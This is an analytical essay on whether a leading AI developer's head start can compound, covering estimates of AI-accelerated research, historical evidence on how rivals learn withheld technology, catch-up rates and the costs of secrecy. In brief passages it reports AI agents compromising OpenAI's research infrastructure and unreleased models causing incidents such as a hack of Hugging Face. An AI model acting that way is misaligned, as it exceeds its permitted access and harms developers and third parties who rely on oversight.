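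Tadepalli uses a model in which the rate of software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If AI multiplies research labour by 2.5 and the company also multiplies its experimental compute by 2.5, software progress becomes 2.5 times faster. Without the extra compute, labour would have to grow 5.3-fold to have the same effect. Tadepalli's argument is plausible, but it assumes the company expanded its compute as much as AI expanded its research labour, so it does not show how much each contributed to the acceleration.

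### From faster researchers to faster progress

Faster researchers do not speed up AI progress by the same amount, because other inputs matter too. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not take part in its assessment, tried to work backwards from the overall figure. Models improve through both better software and more training compute, so if training compute keeps growing at its old rate, software has to improve more than twice as fast to double the overall rate of progress. It would have to improve three times as fast if the two had contributed equally, or 2.5 times as fast if software had contributed two-thirds.

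Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. If labour and experimental compute are equally important, labour has to speed up by the square of the speed-up in software progress. Cotra uses a software speed-up of two to three times, which implies a labour speed-up of four to nine times. She raises this to perhaps ten because a lab that has been moving faster for months has also used up the easier ideas faster.

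Cotra notes that Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, which fits her estimate surprisingly well, but self-reports are weak support. In a 2025 trial by METR, experienced programmers thought AI tools had made them 20 percent faster when the tools had made them 19 percent slower. Today's tools are far better, so the slowdown is weak evidence about 2026, but people may still misjudge how much time they save. Cotra's estimate would also be too high if Tadepalli is right about experimental compute.

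She pictures a tenfold labour speed-up as a researcher experiencing ten days for every day that passes outside, rather than gaining nine new colleagues. She doubts that Anthropic could have achieved the same speed-up by hiring any number of people. If she is right, AI weakens one of the main reasons crash programmes are inefficient, which is that larger teams spend more time coordinating.

Measures of activity show larger speed-ups than measures of progress. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Thomas Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that this implies a researcher's effective output more than doubled, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. This is his own view, and some of his colleagues disagree. *My picture of the present in AI*, which predates METR's assessment, estimated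 a speed-up of 1.6 times for engineering work but only about 1.15 times for AI progress.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives similar measures of the company's own work. It reports that by mid-August OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of AI agent time for every day of human work. Until June, agent time had been lower than human working time. At the prices OpenAI charges customers, the median researcher was using more than $600 of AI output a day, and the heaviest-using tenth more than $7,000.

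These figures measure how much researchers use agents, and an agent running for eight hours may accomplish much less or much more than a person would. Agents had become more successful at the tasks researchers gave them, but people still had to step in during more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning made up a tiny share of what the agents wrote. Researchers were running more experiments than ever, but OpenAI also had more computing power. The company does not expect overall progress to rise as fast as these numbers, and it says computing power may become a tighter limit as other obstacles disappear.

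A lab's speed can also drop suddenly. In July, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and for two weeks it stopped reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results) on its newest models intended for release. If a leader with a three-month lead stopped completely for two weeks while its follower continued, it would lose about 15 percent of that lead. A partial stop slows a lab less. When OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model in August, researchers moved most of the freed computing power to other models.

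### Whether rivals get the same speed-up

METR compared Anthropic with its own past, so its estimate does not measure Anthropic's speed advantage over any rival. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI, and that this was starting to happen across the industry. OpenAI's report of rising agent use fits that description.

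METR's estimate falls to 1.4 times when it includes models from other developers. Those developers may have accelerated less, but Bot Mutiny reports two other possible explanations from METR. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies. Dividing 1.9 by 1.4 would therefore not reliably estimate Anthropic's speed relative to its rivals.

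More comparable figures may become available. In September 2026 Anthropic said that its Claude models "lead" 26 percent of its AI research and development (Campbell 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes this share as one of several public measures of AI development. If competitors published the same figure, defined in the same way, an assessor could at least see who was automating research sooner.

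Followers can also buy tools from the leader. *My picture of the present in AI* says Anthropic's public models might speed up engineering more than OpenAI's internal ones do, in which case outsiders could gain more than OpenAI. It also says most Google DeepMind staff might use Anthropic's models.

How much this helps depends on how long the follower waits for equally good tools. Suppose the leader is three months ahead when a new model doubles its speed. If the follower gets an equally good model three months later, the leader will by then be ahead by six months of work at the old pace. The follower can do that work in three months at its doubled speed, so the time lead is still three months. If the follower gets the model after one month, the time lead falls to two months. If it has to wait six months, the time lead rises to four and a half months.

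The same holds for a speed-up of any size. Better research tools lengthen the leader's time lead only if the follower gets them after a delay longer than the original lead. A leader can lengthen the delay by keeping its best models to itself, while leaks shorten it.

A follower with the same tools as the leader may still adapt more slowly, because it also needs money and chips to use them. In *OpenAI's research agents show how frontier labs could compound their advantage*, Mink suggests that early access to new models and large budgets for running them could reinforce each other. At list prices, a company with 1,000 researchers who each used $600 of AI output a day would spend about $150 million a year, assuming 250 working days. OpenAI runs its own models, so it pays only the operating costs.

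Computing power for experiments may be harder to match than access to a model. In the formula that Tadepalli uses, a company with twice the experimental compute of a rival improves its software about 1.37 times as fast, even if both have the same researchers and AI tools. If its models also improved 1.37 times as fast, its time lead would grow by more than four months a year, and the rival could not stop this by buying better AI tools that the leader also had.

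## Estimating how quickly rivals learn what the leader withholds

A leader that improves faster than its rivals gains little if they can soon use its discoveries. To judge how long secrecy will protect a lead, an assessor has to estimate how quickly rivals will learn what the leader knows and how much longer they will take to match its capabilities. Rivals may learn of a discovery within months but still need decades to build a working copy.

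### How withheld knowledge gets out

*Appropriating the Returns from Industrial Research and Development* (Levin, Klevorick and colleagues, 1987) reports a survey of 650 research executives in 130 American industries on how firms learn about a competitor's new technology. The executives rated each method from 1 (not at all effective) to 7 (very effective). Independent research scored highest, averaging 5.0 for new products and 4.8 for new production processes. Taking a product apart scored 4.8 for products but 4.1 for processes. Hiring the competitor's researchers scored about 4, and talking to its employees scored 3.6.

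Rivals who work on the same problem may find the same answer without any leak, and a leader can do little about this. Rediscovery takes longer if few people are looking or the search needs scarce equipment. A leader can slow it by hiring the people most likely to succeed, or by persuading its government to restrict exports of the equipment.

Reverse engineering means studying a product to work out how it was made, so it requires a copy of the product. Some electronics firms have sealed their circuits in epoxy resin to make reverse engineering harder. A leader can also keep the product and sell only what it produces, but rivals can still distill an AI model by training their own model on its outputs.

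Employees who change jobs take what they remember with them. Employers try to prevent this with confidentiality agreements and clauses that forbid working for a competitor, but California, where several leading AI developers are based, does not enforce those clauses. Employees who stay may talk too. *The Sources of Innovation* (von Hippel, 1988) found that engineers at rival firms often get to know each other at conferences and later trade proprietary know-how. In at least one industry, nearly all were willing to. A leader can divide a project so that few people understand all of it, and can pay those few in shares that they lose if they leave.

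Suppliers learn about the leader's plans from what it orders, and they may sell the same equipment to its rivals. Customers learn what a product can do, and the leader usually wants them to, because otherwise they would not buy it. The leader can reduce the risk from suppliers by signing exclusive contracts or, if it can afford to, by making important parts in-house.

Spies can take a great deal at once, but they mostly get what somebody has written down. Vetting staff, isolating computers and letting fewer people open a file all slow theft. However, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued, AI companies do not yet have security that would stop a determined state.

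Finally, rivals can learn from the news that an approach works, because they can then spend heavily on it without fear that it is a dead end. When OpenAI released a preview of its o1 reasoning model in September 2024, it said it had used reinforcement learning but hid the model's full reasoning and did not publish the training method. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which had similar scores in mathematics and programming. A leader can prevent this only by keeping the achievement itself secret, which is hard to do while selling it or using it to raise money.

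### How long learning and copying take

In 1985, the economist Edwin Mansfield published the first systematic data on how quickly industrial information leaks. His survey of 100 American firms found that rivals generally learned of a decision to develop a new product or process within 12 to 18 months, and generally had detailed information about what it was and how it worked within about a year.

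A rival then still has to make its own version. In 1981, Mansfield, Mark Schwartz and Samuel Wagner studied how long this takes, using 48 new products from the chemical, drug, electronics and machinery industries. Competitors had already imitated 34 of them, and the innovating firms estimated what imitating the other 14 would require. On average, imitation cost 65 percent as much as the original innovation and took 70 percent as long, as Mansfield reports in *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation*. But for about half of the products, imitation took less than 40 percent of the original time or longer than the original. For one product in seven, imitation cost at least as much as the innovation, often because the innovator had know-how that no patent disclosed.

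Combining the two studies shows how much an early leak can shorten a lead. Suppose a leader takes three years from the decision to develop a product to its launch. A follower that needs 70 percent of that time and starts only at the launch will be 25 months behind. If it learns of the project 12 to 18 months after the decision and starts at once, it will be only one to seven months behind. The real gap would probably be longer, because the follower would have to start without a finished product to study. But the estimate suggests that a leader should try to hide what it is working on as well as its methods.

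Levin and colleagues also asked how long a capable competitor would need to duplicate an innovation. For a major new process without a patent, respondents in 84 of 129 industries put the typical time at one to three years, and those in only 22 put it at a year or less. For a typical new product without a patent, respondents in 85 of the 129 industries estimated a year or less. In 110 of 127 industries, though, duplicating a major unpatented process cost more than half as much as the original research.

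The executives rated being first as better protection than secrecy. Being first scored 5.1 out of 7 for processes and 5.4 for products, while secrecy scored 4.3 and 3.6. Levin and colleagues say secrecy scored lower for products because firms want customers to see and use them, whereas a process can stay inside the factory. An AI developer's training methods, and any model it uses only for its own research, are like a process in this respect, while a model it sells is a product.

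*Protecting Their Intellectual Assets* (Cohen, Nelson and Walsh, 2000) surveyed 1,478 American industrial laboratories in 1994 and found more confidence in secrecy than the earlier survey had. The laboratories reported that secrecy had effectively protected just over half of their product innovations, about the same share as being first to market, and that patents had protected the fewest. They rated secrecy clearly the most effective protection for processes. Across the 33 industries that can be compared, the number where secrecy ranked first or second for protecting products rose from none in the earlier survey to 24 in 1994.

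Cohen and colleagues did not know why secrecy had gained importance. The two surveys used different scales, but other American evidence from the 1990s also suggested that secrecy had become more important. However, Japanese firms asked the same questions at about the same time rated secrecy the least effective of the main forms of protection. The answers also don't show how long the secrets lasted. A firm may rate secrecy as effective if it protects profits for two years, but that would be too short for a leader that needs five years to turn its lead into power.

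### Why a rival that knows the method may still fail

In a 1990 paper, Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal defined *absorptive capacity* as a firm's ability to recognise valuable outside knowledge, assimilate it and use it. They argued that this ability depends mostly on what the firm already knows, and that firms build it by doing their own research. A laboratory that has never trained a large AI model would learn much less from a stolen training manual than one that had trained a slightly smaller model the year before.

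Firms can become particularly good at absorbing technology developed elsewhere. Mansfield's *Industrial Innovation in Japan and the United States* found that Japanese firms tended to develop new products and processes faster and more cheaply than American firms, but apparently only when the innovation was based on technology from outside the firm. An assessor who measured only how fast such a firm made its own discoveries would underestimate how quickly it could catch up.

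Even when a leader keeps nothing secret, rivals may struggle to copy it because nobody fully understands what makes it efficient. Steven Lippman and Richard Rumelt showed in 1982 how this could keep some firms ahead even if anyone was free to enter the industry. In their model of *uncertain imitability*, a firm finds out how efficient it is only after paying to enter. If each attempt costs $100 million and has a one-in-ten chance of matching the leader, a follower should expect to spend $1 billion before it succeeds, and it might give up long before that.

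Copying can also fail when the follower gets almost everything right. *Imitation of Complex Strategies* (Rivkin, 2000) models a strategy as a set of choices that affect one another. Fifty yes-or-no choices allow more than a quadrillion combinations, too many for a follower to try. A follower that improves one choice at a time soon reaches a combination that any single change would make worse, even though a very different combination would be much better. If it copies the leader instead, small errors can make the strategy perform much worse.

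As a simplification, suppose the leader's method consists of 50 choices, and each adds to the leader's advantage only if the choices it depends on are also right. The follower copies each choice correctly with probability p. If each contribution requires k correct choices, including the choice itself, the follower can expect to gain a share p^k of the leader's advantage over an average competitor.

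| Choices that must all be right for each contribution (k) | Advantage kept if p is 95% | Advantage kept if p is 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 99% |
| 11 | 57% | 90% |
| 50 | 8% | 61% |

At 95 percent accuracy, the follower gets two or three of the 50 choices wrong on average. If the choices are independent, it loses 5 percent of the advantage. If every choice depends on all the others, it loses 92 percent. A follower that could test parts separately or hire someone from the leader's team would do better.

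Complexity can also hinder a leader trying to repeat its success in a new factory or market. Rivkin's later paper, *Reproducing Knowledge*, finds that the leader's better information helps it most when methods are moderately complex. Rivals can copy simple methods about as easily as the leader can repeat them, and very complex methods are equally hard for both to reproduce. Withholding information is therefore most useful for moderately complex methods.

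A thief can copy a computer file without errors, so somebody who stole the trained parameters of an AI model would have the whole model, however many choices went into making it, and would need only suitable computers to run it. The thief might still be unable to train a better one. Theft can therefore close the capability gap in a day while leaving most of the gap in research skill, so an assessor should estimate the two gaps separately.

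### Britain's bans on exporting machines and skills

Britain tried for more than a century to keep its industrial methods at home. From 1718 Parliament punished people who recruited skilled workers to go abroad. From 1750 it also banned exports of tools for making wool and silk textiles, and later of cotton machinery, models and plans.

Richard Arkwright opened his first water-powered cotton mill at Cromford, England, in 1771. By 1784 the merchant Johann Gottfried Brügelmann had used industrial espionage to build a similar mill near Düsseldorf. In Rhode Island, the merchant Moses Brown had bought spinning machines modelled on Arkwright's, but his workers could not get them to run properly. Samuel Slater, who had trained in a mill owned by Arkwright's former partner, left England in 1789 without drawings and without telling anyone his trade. By the end of 1790 he had working machines in Brown's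 mill.

Brown's case shows why the ban on emigration mattered more than the ban on exporting machinery. He had the design but lacked someone who knew how to build and adjust the equipment. But customs officers could not detect what a traveller knew, and one experienced person could supply the missing skill because the machines were still fairly simple. Parliament repealed the ban on emigration in 1824 and the ban on exporting machinery in 1843.

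The technology took about 13 years to reach Germany and 19 to reach the United States. It is hard to say how much of this delay the laws caused, since both places also had few people who could build such machines. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, which models whether an early lead in AI could compound, uses Britain as an example of a lead that eroded despite efforts to protect it. Britain's lead in machinery did erode, but the country remained the world's largest exporter of cotton cloth until the 1930s, when Japan overtook it. Rivals had been able to spin cotton by machine for well over a century by then, but Britain had kept other advantages, including experienced workers, specialised suppliers and established customers.

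### Why stealth fighters are harder to copy than battleships

*Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2019) argues that advanced weapons have become so complex that they are much harder to copy than they were a century ago. One or two skilled emigrants would not be enough to copy a modern fighter aircraft. The paper compares Germany's response to HMS Dreadnought, the British battleship that made earlier ones obsolete in 1906, with China's response to the F-22, an American stealth fighter. Germany commissioned its first comparable battleship three years later, in 1909. China's J-20 entered service in 2017, 12 years after the F-22, and Gilli and Gilli do not consider it the F-22's equal.

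A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. The F-4 Phantom of 1958 had 1,000 lines of software, and the F-35 of 2015 had 5.6 million. Each additional part can interfere with others, and very small errors matter. Three screw heads that stick out by less than an eighth of an inch can make a stealth aircraft visible to radar.

Much of the knowledge needed to prevent such errors is *tacit*: people gain it from experience and cannot fully write it down. In an interview with Gady (2019), *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can’t Steal Its Way*, the researcher Mauro Gilli said that designs stolen through cyberespionage are useful but may be out of date, leave out technical details, or fail to explain how to fit the parts together. He said that China had worked on fighter jet engines since the 1980s and had spent more than $20 billion on them in the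 previous decade, yet its most advanced engines still exploded in ground tests.

Civilian industry is also less help than it used to be. During the First World War, car makers could switch to making aircraft and tanks because these required much the same tools and skills as cars. Japan's F-2 fighter, based on the American F-16, was no better than the F-16C and cost at least twice as much, even though Japan led the world in several high-technology industries in the 1980s and 1990s and had worked with the United States on weapons for decades.

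Gilli and Gilli also describe a case in which the Soviet Union stole a technique it could not use. It learned how the United States made quiet submarine propellers from the spy ring of John Walker, a US Navy communications specialist, but its milling machines were not accurate enough to produce them. Later sales of equipment weaken the example, however. In the early 1980s the Japanese company Toshiba Machine and the Norwegian company Kongsberg illegally sold the Soviet Union suitable machines and controls. Soviet submarines became quieter, though experts disagree about how much the machines contributed. A follower that lacks one crucial tool may therefore be years behind only for as long as it cannot buy that tool.

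The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019) similarly objects that governments restrict exports of military technology because complexity alone does not stop it from spreading, so export controls and intellectual property law may explain part of China's delay. The article adds that Gilli and Gilli say little about the arms trade, through which even great powers obtain advanced weapons. Testimony in *Factors influencing the advancement of China's military technology*, published by the USCC, a US congressional commission, attributed the improvement in Chinese weapons mainly to a combination of better manufacturing and foreign technology acquired through trade and espionage. As Chinese factories improved, they could make more use of stolen designs.

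Other critics think that a sufficiently determined state will succeed. The Gillis answered that some skills take decades to acquire however badly a government wants them. Their evidence on engines is now out of date, since China made slow but continued progress and was showing J-20s with Chinese-made engines by 2021. The Gillis had criticised Michael Horowitz for writing that specific technologies are not difficult to copy, and he also responded, in *Military-Technological Imitation and Rising Powers* (Horowitz, Pasandideh and colleagues, 2019).

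A rival may not need to copy the leader's weapon. Gady pointed out that an anti-ship missile costs about a million dollars or less, whereas the newest American aircraft carrier cost over $13 billion. Mauro Gilli agreed that countermeasures are often much cheaper than the weapons they defeat, but noted that China was building carriers too. He also said in 2019 that the debate about drone warfare had almost completely faded, which he saw as confirming the pair's earlier view that drones would not spread as easily as people expected. Russia and Ukraine have since used cheap drones in enormous numbers. The argument from complexity is convincing for the most advanced aircraft and submarines, but complexity gives a leader little protection where something simple works well enough.

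### Turning the evidence into a catch-up rate

The *catch-up rate* is the share of the remaining gap that closes each year when nothing widens it. It is easier to estimate from the *half-life*, the time it takes for half of the gap to close. If the half-life is h years, the catch-up rate is 1 − 2^(−1/h). With a half-life of three years, about 21 percent of the remaining gap closes each year.

An assessor can calculate a half-life from the share of past advances that rivals have matched. If a share s remains unmatched after t years, and rivals are equally likely to match each remaining advance in any year, then

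h = t × ln 2 / ln(1/s).

In the 1981 study, competitors imitated 60 percent of the successful patented products within four years, so s is 0.4 and the half-life is 3.0 years. The estimate is rough because success attracts imitators and patents disclose information. A product also counts as matched once any competitor has copied it, so a particular follower would usually take longer.

The other evidence gives less precise figures. Mansfield's finding that details leak within about a year suggests a half-life of a year or less for information. The duplication times that Levin and colleagues collected suggest one to three years for major innovations. Even published research can take years to have an effect. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* used citations to measure how ideas pass between American firms and found that the most common delay was 3.3 years for science and 4.8 years for technology.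 The J-20 suggests 12 years or more for a very complex weapon, though one aircraft is weak evidence for any rate.

| What the follower needs | Half-life in years | Share of the gap that closes each year |
|---|---|---|
| Information about a new product or process | 1 or less | 50% or more |
| A working version of an industrial innovation | 1 to 3 | 21% to 50% |
| A working version of a very complex weapon | 12 or more | 6% or less |

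A half-life of one to three years is a reasonable starting range for a method that a competent rival could use with equipment it already has. Most leads contain several kinds of advantage, though, so a single half-life can mislead. Suppose 60 percent of a gap is methods with a half-life of one year and 40 percent is manufacturing skill with a half-life of 12 years. The first half of the gap closes in about two years, but the next quarter takes about six more. An assessor who projected the early rate would expect the follower to catch up much sooner than it would.

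The rates for the separate routes also add up. Suppose rediscovery alone would give a half-life of three years, staff moves alone four years, and theft alone six years. If the routes work independently, the combined rate is 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/6 = 3/4 of a halving per year, which gives a half-life of 16 months. Perfect security against theft would lengthen it only to about 21 months, because rivals would still hire the leader's staff and make their own discoveries.

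Kokotajlo expects leaks to speed up less than research does. But if research by both the leader and its rivals becomes ten times faster, rediscovery should speed up too, even if staff moves and theft do not. In the same example, the half-life falls from 16 months to just over three. Those three months contain as much progress as 32 months did before, so the leader's secrets last through twice as much progress but only a fifth as much time. A half-life from the industrial surveys is therefore likely to be too long for a period in which AI systems do most of the research on both sides.

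The best evidence about a particular leader is its own record. An assessor could list the advances it withheld in the past and note when a rival first matched each one. If rivals had matched six out of ten within a year, the formula would give a half-life of about nine months. With only ten cases, though, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from about four months to 2.3 years. The true half-life could also be shorter than this estimate, because rivals may have matched some of the advances in secret.

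## Counting what secrecy costs the leader

A leader that keeps a discovery secret gives up the money it could have earned by selling it. It also gives up users' feedback, criticism from outside experts, recruits who want to publish, and whatever others would have traded for the discovery. Secrecy therefore widens a lead only if it slows the follower by a larger proportion than it slows the leader.

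Suppose a leader that shares its discoveries is 1.5 times as fast as its follower. If withholding them slows the follower by 25 percent and the leader by 10 percent, the leader becomes 1.8 times as fast as the follower. If withholding instead slows the follower by 10 percent and the leader by 25 percent, the leader is only 1.25 times as fast and would have done better to share.

### Testing Kokotajlo's list

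Kokotajlo's 2021 review includes a table of factors that might shorten or lengthen a lead. Factors that might shorten it include leaks and the income a leader loses by not selling its innovations. Those that might lengthen it are exclusive use of the withheld ideas, lobbying for rules that hold back competitors, the talent and investment that a known leader attracts, and snowball effects such as gaining data from more users. A leader can't gain some of these advantages while staying secret.

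Losing income matters mainly because income pays for computing power. In the formula Tadepalli uses, a developer with half the experimental compute improves its software about 27 percent more slowly. Kokotajlo expected investors to make up for missing sales, but investors may also want sales. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) describes investor pressure on AI companies, including the newly listed Anthropic, to release models.

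Preventing leaks also takes staff and time. Anthropic postponed pre-training (the first and largest stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei said the delay helped the company move people to security and monitoring, and find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

A leader can lobby the government to restrain its rivals with or without secrecy, but the government may restrain the leader instead. *Are frontier models really too dangerous?* cites a report by The Information that OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of business customers because the US government asked it to. Such pressure makes release harder without restricting internal use, so it can encourage the leader to withhold models.

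A leader can't use a lead it keeps secret to attract recruits. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that many of the thousands of people Anthropic has recruited joined because it was known for some responsible practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, suspects that some candidates name such a practice to show that they fit the company's culture. The economist Scott Stern (2004) provides better evidence. He compared the job offers that individual biologists received and found that employers that let scientists publish offered lower pay, which suggests that a secretive employer has to pay more for the same person.

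Developers can get some of the publicity of a release without releasing the model. Mills (2026) reports in the Axios article *AI employees sound alarm* that an Anthropic mathematician presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that used an unreleased version of Claude. But rivals also learn from such a result what is now possible.

Snowball effects depend even more on openness, because a leader gets no customer data from a product that only its own staff use. It can learn from their use, but they will not try everything that millions of customers would.

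The table leaves out mistakes that outsiders could have corrected. For example, METR writes that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted from the assessment of its acceleration could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and that researchers at both organisations were significantly uncertain about it. Other experts might have helped to resolve this uncertainty, but they could not see the data.

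Kokotajlo's table also omits the discoveries that rivals would share in exchange for the leader's. Suppose the leader makes ten discoveries a year, five followers make four each, and no two are the same. If the followers publish everything, a secretive leader can use 30 discoveries and each follower can use 20. If the followers share only with those who share in return, a secretive leader has only its own ten, while each follower still has 20. If the leader shared too, everyone would have 30. Whether secrecy benefits the leader can therefore depend less on its own policy than on whether the followers let it read their work without sharing its own.

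### When rivals shared

The economist Robert Allen described such an exchange in 1983 and called it *collective invention*. In the Cleveland district of north-east England, rival ironmakers told each other how their blast furnaces performed, informally and in papers for engineering societies. Between the 1850s and the 1870s they raised the height of new furnaces from about 50 feet to 80 feet or more, and the temperature of the air blown into them from about 600 to 1,400 degrees Fahrenheit. Both changes saved fuel. *Collective invention (2004)*, a summary of Allen's paper, points out that potential competitors could learn the best methods as easily as existing competitors could.

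The ironmakers had good reason to share. The P2P Foundation's *User Firms in the 18th Century Iron Industry* explains that furnaces were expensive and nobody could predict how a design change would affect one. If ten firms each built one furnace and compared results, each learned from ten experiments but paid for only one.

Steam engines in Cornish mines became much more efficient after the industry moved from restriction to sharing. James Watt patented a much more efficient steam engine in 1769, and mine owners, who needed engines to pump out water, resented his refusal to license it cheaply. After the patent expired in 1800, they could legally modify the design, as P2P Foundation's *Collective Invention of Steam Engines* recounts. From 1811 a journal, *Lean's Engine Reporter*, published the performance of individual engines. By the 1840s the average engine did more than three times as much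 pumping per bushel of coal. Nuvolari (2001), in *Collective Invention during the British Industrial Revolution*, argues that such sharing was a crucial source of innovation, alongside individual inventors and firms.

Neither case shows that a leader should share. Cornish mines hardly competed with one another, because no single mine could set the price of copper and many investors owned shares in several mines. Allen suggested that Cleveland firms benefited when better furnaces raised the value of the iron ore they owned, and that too many engineers knew the designs for firms to keep them secret easily. The Cleveland firms also did not share everything freely, since reaching the highest temperatures required patented stoves. *Knowledge Sharing among Inventors*, a survey of historical cases, finds that sharing sometimes coexisted with patents and sometimes did not.

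It is also hard to know how often innovators did better by sharing than by keeping secrets. Bessen and Nuvolari argue that sharing among innovators was not at all exceptional, but journals record only the designs that people shared. The records therefore show that sharing was fairly common, but they don't show that it was usually the better choice.

Firms can also share with some rivals and not others. Meyer's *Episodes of Collective Invention* includes American steelmaking from 1866 to 1885 as another case. Steelmakers who licensed the pooled patents for the Bessemer process exchanged plant designs, while firms without a licence could not legally use the process. A leader could join such a group, but its followers could also form one without the leader.

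AnnaLee Saxenian's 1994 book *Regional Advantage* makes the best-known modern case for sharing. It compares Silicon Valley with Route 128, the technology district around Boston. The two had similar numbers of technology workers in 1975, but over the next 15 years Silicon Valley added about three times as many jobs. Saxenian attributed the difference to Silicon Valley's culture, in which engineers changed employers often and discussed problems with friends at rival firms, and companies relied on outside suppliers. The large Boston firms kept more work in-house and expected loyalty from their staff.

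One of her examples is Apollo Computer, near Boston, which began selling engineering workstations in 1981, a year before Sun Microsystems in California. Apollo built its machines around its own operating system and network, whereas Sun used standard components and published its specifications so that others could build compatible products. Sun had overtaken Apollo by the late 1980s, and Hewlett-Packard bought Apollo in 1989.

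Critics have offered other explanations for Silicon Valley's success. The legal scholar Ronald Gilson argued in 1999 that the culture Saxenian described depended on California's refusal to enforce clauses that stop employees from joining a competitor. A 2006 study by Bruce Fallick, Charles Fleischman and James Rebitzer gave him some support, finding that computer workers changed employers more often in Silicon Valley than in clusters outside California, but about as often as in other Californian clusters. The Boston firms also depended heavily on minicomputers and military contracts, and demand for both fell in the 1980s. A comparison of two regions cannot separate these causes.

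A region whose firms share knowledge can do well while its leading firm does badly. Fairchild Semiconductor was Silicon Valley's most important chip company in the early 1960s. Its employees left to start dozens of competitors, including Intel, and it had lost its leading position by the end of the decade. The evidence from Cleveland, Cornwall and California suggests that sharing speeds up a group of firms, but gives much less reason to think that the leading firm keeps its lead.

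### Bostrom on openness in AI

Bostrom (2017), in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, asks whether openness in AI development is good for the world, rather than for the leader. He expects mostly benefits in the short run, since more people can use an idea once its inventor publishes it. He also explains that a profit-seeking firm might do open research to build absorptive capacity, the ability to understand and use outside research. A developer that cut itself off might gradually lose this capacity.

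In the longer run, the effects of openness depend largely on what a developer is open about. Bostrom thinks openness about safety measures and a project's goals is plausibly good for both people alive today and future generations. Openness about source code, scientific results and possibly capabilities worries him more, because it could bring competitors closer together around the time advanced AI arrives. The winner might then be unable to use any safety method that causes a delay or limits performance. For example, a developer with a six-month lead could spend three months testing its system and still finish first, but one with a two-month lead could not.

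This makes secrecy useful even to a leader that does not want to dominate anyone, because a longer lead gives it time to be careful. But the same lead could give it more power over everyone else. Bostrom's argument also assumes that the leader would spend the extra time on safety, but a leader unsure how close its rivals are might not.

### Using a model before releasing it

AI developers in 2026 withhold models as well as methods. An *internal model* is one that its developer uses but has not released. The developer can use it for research while competitors have only older models.

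Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding product Codex, wrote in September that the company's Astra model was "probably our biggest competitive advantage while it wasn’t generally available". He added that the productivity gain let OpenAI bring some plans forward from mid-2027 to its 2026 developer conference (post reproduced in Liberty, 2026, *Living One Model Ahead*). This is one manager's account of his own products, so it does not show that OpenAI's research moved six months further ahead of its rivals.

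By the time competitors could use Astra, OpenAI had a better model. On September 8 it announced that a model "significantly more capable" than Astra had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Liberty asks whether a private lead like this compounds faster than it spreads to rivals. If each internal model helps to build the next before rivals get the last one, releasing the old model does not close the gap. Liberty also notes that rivals may have good internal models of their own, and that an organisation could get more out of a slightly weaker model by using it well.

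In *If it's not safe for the public*, Brinton uses METR's chart of Anthropic's models to estimate the capability gap between the company's internal and public models. Between late February and late September 2026, the models available to most Anthropic staff scored on average about five points higher than its public ones on the company's version of Epoch's capability index. At Epoch's rate of eight points every four months, that is a lead of about two and a half months, though the two indexes may not be comparable.

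In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, Patel (2026) expects the gap between internal and released models to grow. Even if developers keep releasing models after the same number of months, more progress will happen in that time as research speeds up. He thinks the delay itself will also lengthen, because a release requires safeguards, user interfaces, legal work, and training in skills that AI research does not require, such as making presentations. New models may also become unpopular as they replace workers, and a developer may fear that the next release will provoke the government. The benefits of release will fall too, because reaching superintelligence first would earn far more than selling today's models for a little longer.

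*Dwarkesh on public model release* (AdamYedidia, 2026) quotes a passage with Patel's figures, which come from a leaked letter by the investment fund Situational Awareness. According to the letter, Anthropic's own staff account for roughly a third of all Claude use, up from less than 10 percent in the first half of the year. The fund also estimates that training, experiments and internal use take more than 70 percent of Anthropic's computing power.

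If the second figure is right, Anthropic would gain only modestly by dropping its customers. Moving their share of its compute, up to 30 percent, to research would multiply its research compute by at most 1.43. In Tadepalli's formula, software would then improve about 17 percent faster, but Anthropic would lose all the revenue that pays for new chips. That gain is too small to be a strong reason to stop selling altogether. Selling older models and keeping the newest for research makes more sense, because it brings in money without giving rivals the best tools.

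Developers may also withhold models over safety concerns, which gives them the same head start as withholding them for profit. Mills spoke to more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI, who said that many employees no longer believe the most powerful internal models can be safely released. Some want to reserve future models for internal use, and others want to stop training new ones. The sources are anonymous, so it is hard to tell how common these views are.

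Anthropic replied to Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". Mills reports that unreleased models caused some of the industry's most serious incidents, including a hack of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. An internal model may have access to the developer's code and training systems, and an error there could also damage later models. So a leader that avoids the risks of release may still have to slow down if its model misbehaves inside the company.

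### Waiting periods and public release

Two proposals made in late 2026 would limit how much a developer gains from using a new model first. Amodei proposes that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve the capabilities of future ones. A government agency could extend the wait substantially. Patel would also require the developer to release the model, which could help build its successor only after the public had been able to use it for at least 90 days.

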